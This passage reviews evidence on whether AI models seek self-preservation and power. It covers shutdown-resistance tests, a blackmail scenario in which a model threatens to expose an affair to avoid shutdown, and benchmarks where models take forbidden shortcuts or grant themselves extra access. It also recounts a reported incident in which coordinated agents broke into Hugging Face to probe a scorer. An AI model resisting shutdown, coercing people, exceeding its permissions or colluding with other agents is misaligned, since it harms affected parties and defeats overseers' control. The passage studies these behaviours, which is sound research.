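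Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the models were unsure which instruction took priority. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version of the instructions. They used a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it issued the shutdown-triggering command immediately. It complied in 7 per cent of runs with the original instructions and 84 per cent when the instructions asked it to allow shutdown. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied every time.

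The model also complied in every run when the message added that its files would be wiped and a newer model would replace it. Given the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, and the researchers accept that resistance might return in a different test.

Gemini may also have been unsure whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Its written reasoning raised that possibility in a third of the runs where it didn't comply with the original instructions. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might reasonably assume that the real challenge is to get the key anyway.

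In the discussion below the post, a critic argued that unclear instructions don't rule out instrumental convergence. A model might realise that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and comply only because it cares more about explicit orders. One of the researchers distinguished narrow convergence, where a model resists because shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the narrow kind explained all the results. The critic answered that a model could conclude in every new task that it should avoid shutdown, which would be just as dangerous. The researcher disagreed, because developers who control a model's task can also give it rules that override the task.

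All three models complied every time when the shutdown request came after they had submitted their answers, which also supports the narrow explanation. The tests are therefore evidence that a trained system can treat staying on as a means to an assigned task, but little evidence that it values staying on for any other reason.

### Blackmail and replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models in more dramatic scenarios. In the one Thorstad describes, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

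Unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation here. In one version, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal, and the emails described a replacement with the same goals as the current system. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the replacement shared their goals. Lynch and colleagues thought the cause was probably a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and suspicion of the test.

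The evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also points out that the scenario left harmful action as the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the researchers may have measured problem-solving under pressure. The review adds that the test covers only a sudden crisis and doesn't show whether a model would hide its abilities or gather resources years in advance.

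*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares a model's advice in two roles, as a system facing replacement and as the candidate to replace it, using the same performance figures. A model counts as biased if it recommends keeping the old system when that is its own role, but recommends replacing it when it is the candidate. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than 2 per cent better, which made a biased recommendation easiest to justify. This is evidence that a model's role affects its judgement, but the model may only be playing the part it was given.

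### Shortcuts in ordinary work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoided such theatrical situations by giving models routine computer work. Each of seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or overriding a shutdown control. Ten models each did eight versions of every task three times, making 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent.

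Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those cases, each at a rate of about 17 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The differences between versions are more informative than the overall rate. The last four counts in the table follow from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version of the tasks | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
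| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, task described as critical | 4 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

Models took a permitted shortcut far more often when it helped with the task, as we would expect if they chose it as a means to that end. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the number of forbidden shortcuts from 4 to 37. The 5.1 per cent figure includes 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it overstates how often models broke the rules.

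In one blocked task, a team needed 500 more credits to keep its cloud services running at full speed. The model GLM-5.1 took the 500 credits from another team without the required approval and wrote that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Another benchmark, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), tests whether models take more power than their work requires. Seven models maintained a simulated computer system through 2,800 tasks. A model counted as seeking power if, for example, it was asked only to set up secure remote login but also gave itself permanent access. In some versions, the model was told it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the system's tests. After correcting for mistakes by the AI judges that scored the runs, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar estimated power-seeking rates from 0 to about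 5 per cent, depending on the model. The judges detected power-seeking every time models were explicitly prompted to do it, so the low rates are unlikely to be due to judges missing obvious cases.

The two benchmarks have similar rates but measure different things. In *SysAdmin*, a harmless method was always enough to do the job, so the low rates show that models rarely took power they didn't need, but not what they would do if a task required it. The blocked procedures in *Instrumental Choices* are closer to that situation, and the rate there rose to nearly 18 per cent.

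### How training and wording change the rate

If rewarding models for results teaches them to seek power, the tendency should grow during training. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (Yufei He and colleagues, 2025) introduced 76 test questions to investigate this, covering behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying and deception. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same questions to test 16 successive versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think.

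After the model was trained on example answers, an AI judge classed its responses to 25 per cent of the questions as instrumental. After a further stage of training on preferences between answers, the rate was 38 per cent. The developers then used reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to problems that a program could check, such as those in maths and coding. The rate peaked at 46 per cent early in this stage and fell to 12 per cent by the end. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell overall, from 36 to 22 per cent.

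This counts against the view that more reinforcement learning always produces more of this behaviour. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct maths answers gives it little reason to gather resources or deceive anyone. Training on longer, real-world tasks might have a different effect. The models only described what they would do, and a second AI judge agreed with the first on 55 per cent of answers at the peak. Each response also had a length limit, which may have cut off more answers before they reached a plan if later versions reasoned for longer.

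A few words in the instructions can also change the rate. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) proposes measuring this by adding one of two short endings to each question. One encourages the model to keep control of whatever it needs to finish the task, while the other forbids deception and resistance to shutdown. The difference between the two rates measures how easily people can steer the model in either direction.

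In a small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini models took a forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Either a reminder of the rules or an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4. Because the rate varies so much with the setup, it is hard to treat any single figure as a fixed property of a model. Whoever writes the instructions can also make the behaviour more or less common.

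### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest known case was an accident during a test in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers events up to 13 July.

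OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be attacked that way, which left many agents with impossible tasks. About 95 per cent of the agents in the break-in were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

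The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task. They could already produce the answers the test required, but believed an automated scorer would reject any answer obtained by the wrong method. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

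The agents gathered computing resources, information and allies, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. Their behaviour fits the prediction of self-preservation less well, because some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others, and some crashed or ended their own runs in the process. No single agent controlled the group. The most prominent organiser sent about a tenth of all the work assignments while it was active, and agents often announced plans so that others could veto them. A group can therefore seize a great deal of power from outsiders without concentrating it in one member.

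So many agents may have joined for other reasons. A researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had rewarded cooperation in some settings, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. The impossible tasks also gave them a strong reason to look for ways to cheat. But one agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*.

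The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, though copies of that model had joined the attack. They found mistakes in its work and couldn't rule out deliberate ones. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the cases they point out.

### Access for a task and lasting control

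To tell whether an AI system seeks control for its own sake or only to complete a task, we can look at what it does when access no longer helps with the task. Gemini let itself be shut down once it had submitted its answers. GLM-5.1 took only the 500 credits its team needed. Neither case suggests that the system sought control for its own sake.

The Hugging Face evidence suggests the same but is incomplete. The most prominent organiser hoped that the company's systems were connected to the software its group was attacking. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped suddenly, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether they would have given up their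 access after completing their tasks.

The distinction between access for a task and lasting control also depends on how long the task lasts. An agent that has to keep a website online for ten years has a reason to keep its access for that long and to prevent anyone from taking it away. If an agent's goal were to maximise the number of paperclips over a billion years, access for the task would be almost the same as lasting control. Most of these experiments used short tasks, so they provide little evidence about goals of that kind.

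### Why tests of models can't settle the strong form

These cases are most relevant to the claim that trained systems would pursue power. Evidence that models take useful shortcuts supports some of Carlsmith's conditions, such as planning and seeing power as a means, but the evidence that they stop when the rules are clear counts against the idea that any such tendency overrides everything else. Neither kind of evidence addresses Thorstad's claim about catastrophic pursuit of power, since no model in these cases tried to disempower humanity.

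The strong form is a claim about which reachable end state a goal ranks first, and none of the tests measured that. The Hugging Face agents show how far an agent's actions can differ from what its goal ranks first. They were trying to defeat a check that OpenAI had not actually used. As METR understands it, they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. So if the goal was "the scorer records a pass", some of the best reachable end states involved no break-in. The agents attacked a company because they were mistaken about the test, and an idealised optimiser would not make such a mistake.

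The incident offers indirect evidence about whether dividing control wastes resources, which is one part of the argument for concentration. Agents sometimes overwrote one another's work, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. A single controller might have avoided this waste. But the group also achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably couldn't have, and a perfect search could choose a future in which hundreds of agents happen to coordinate without mistakes.

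Good behaviour can't refute the strong form either. GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, which is encouraging evidence about that model. But in the blocked budget task, it behaved well by leaving the team short of credits. A search that ranked end states only by whether the team had enough credits would never return that outcome. It would return one in which the team had enough, perhaps because another team had lost credits or because the finance department had approved the transfer.
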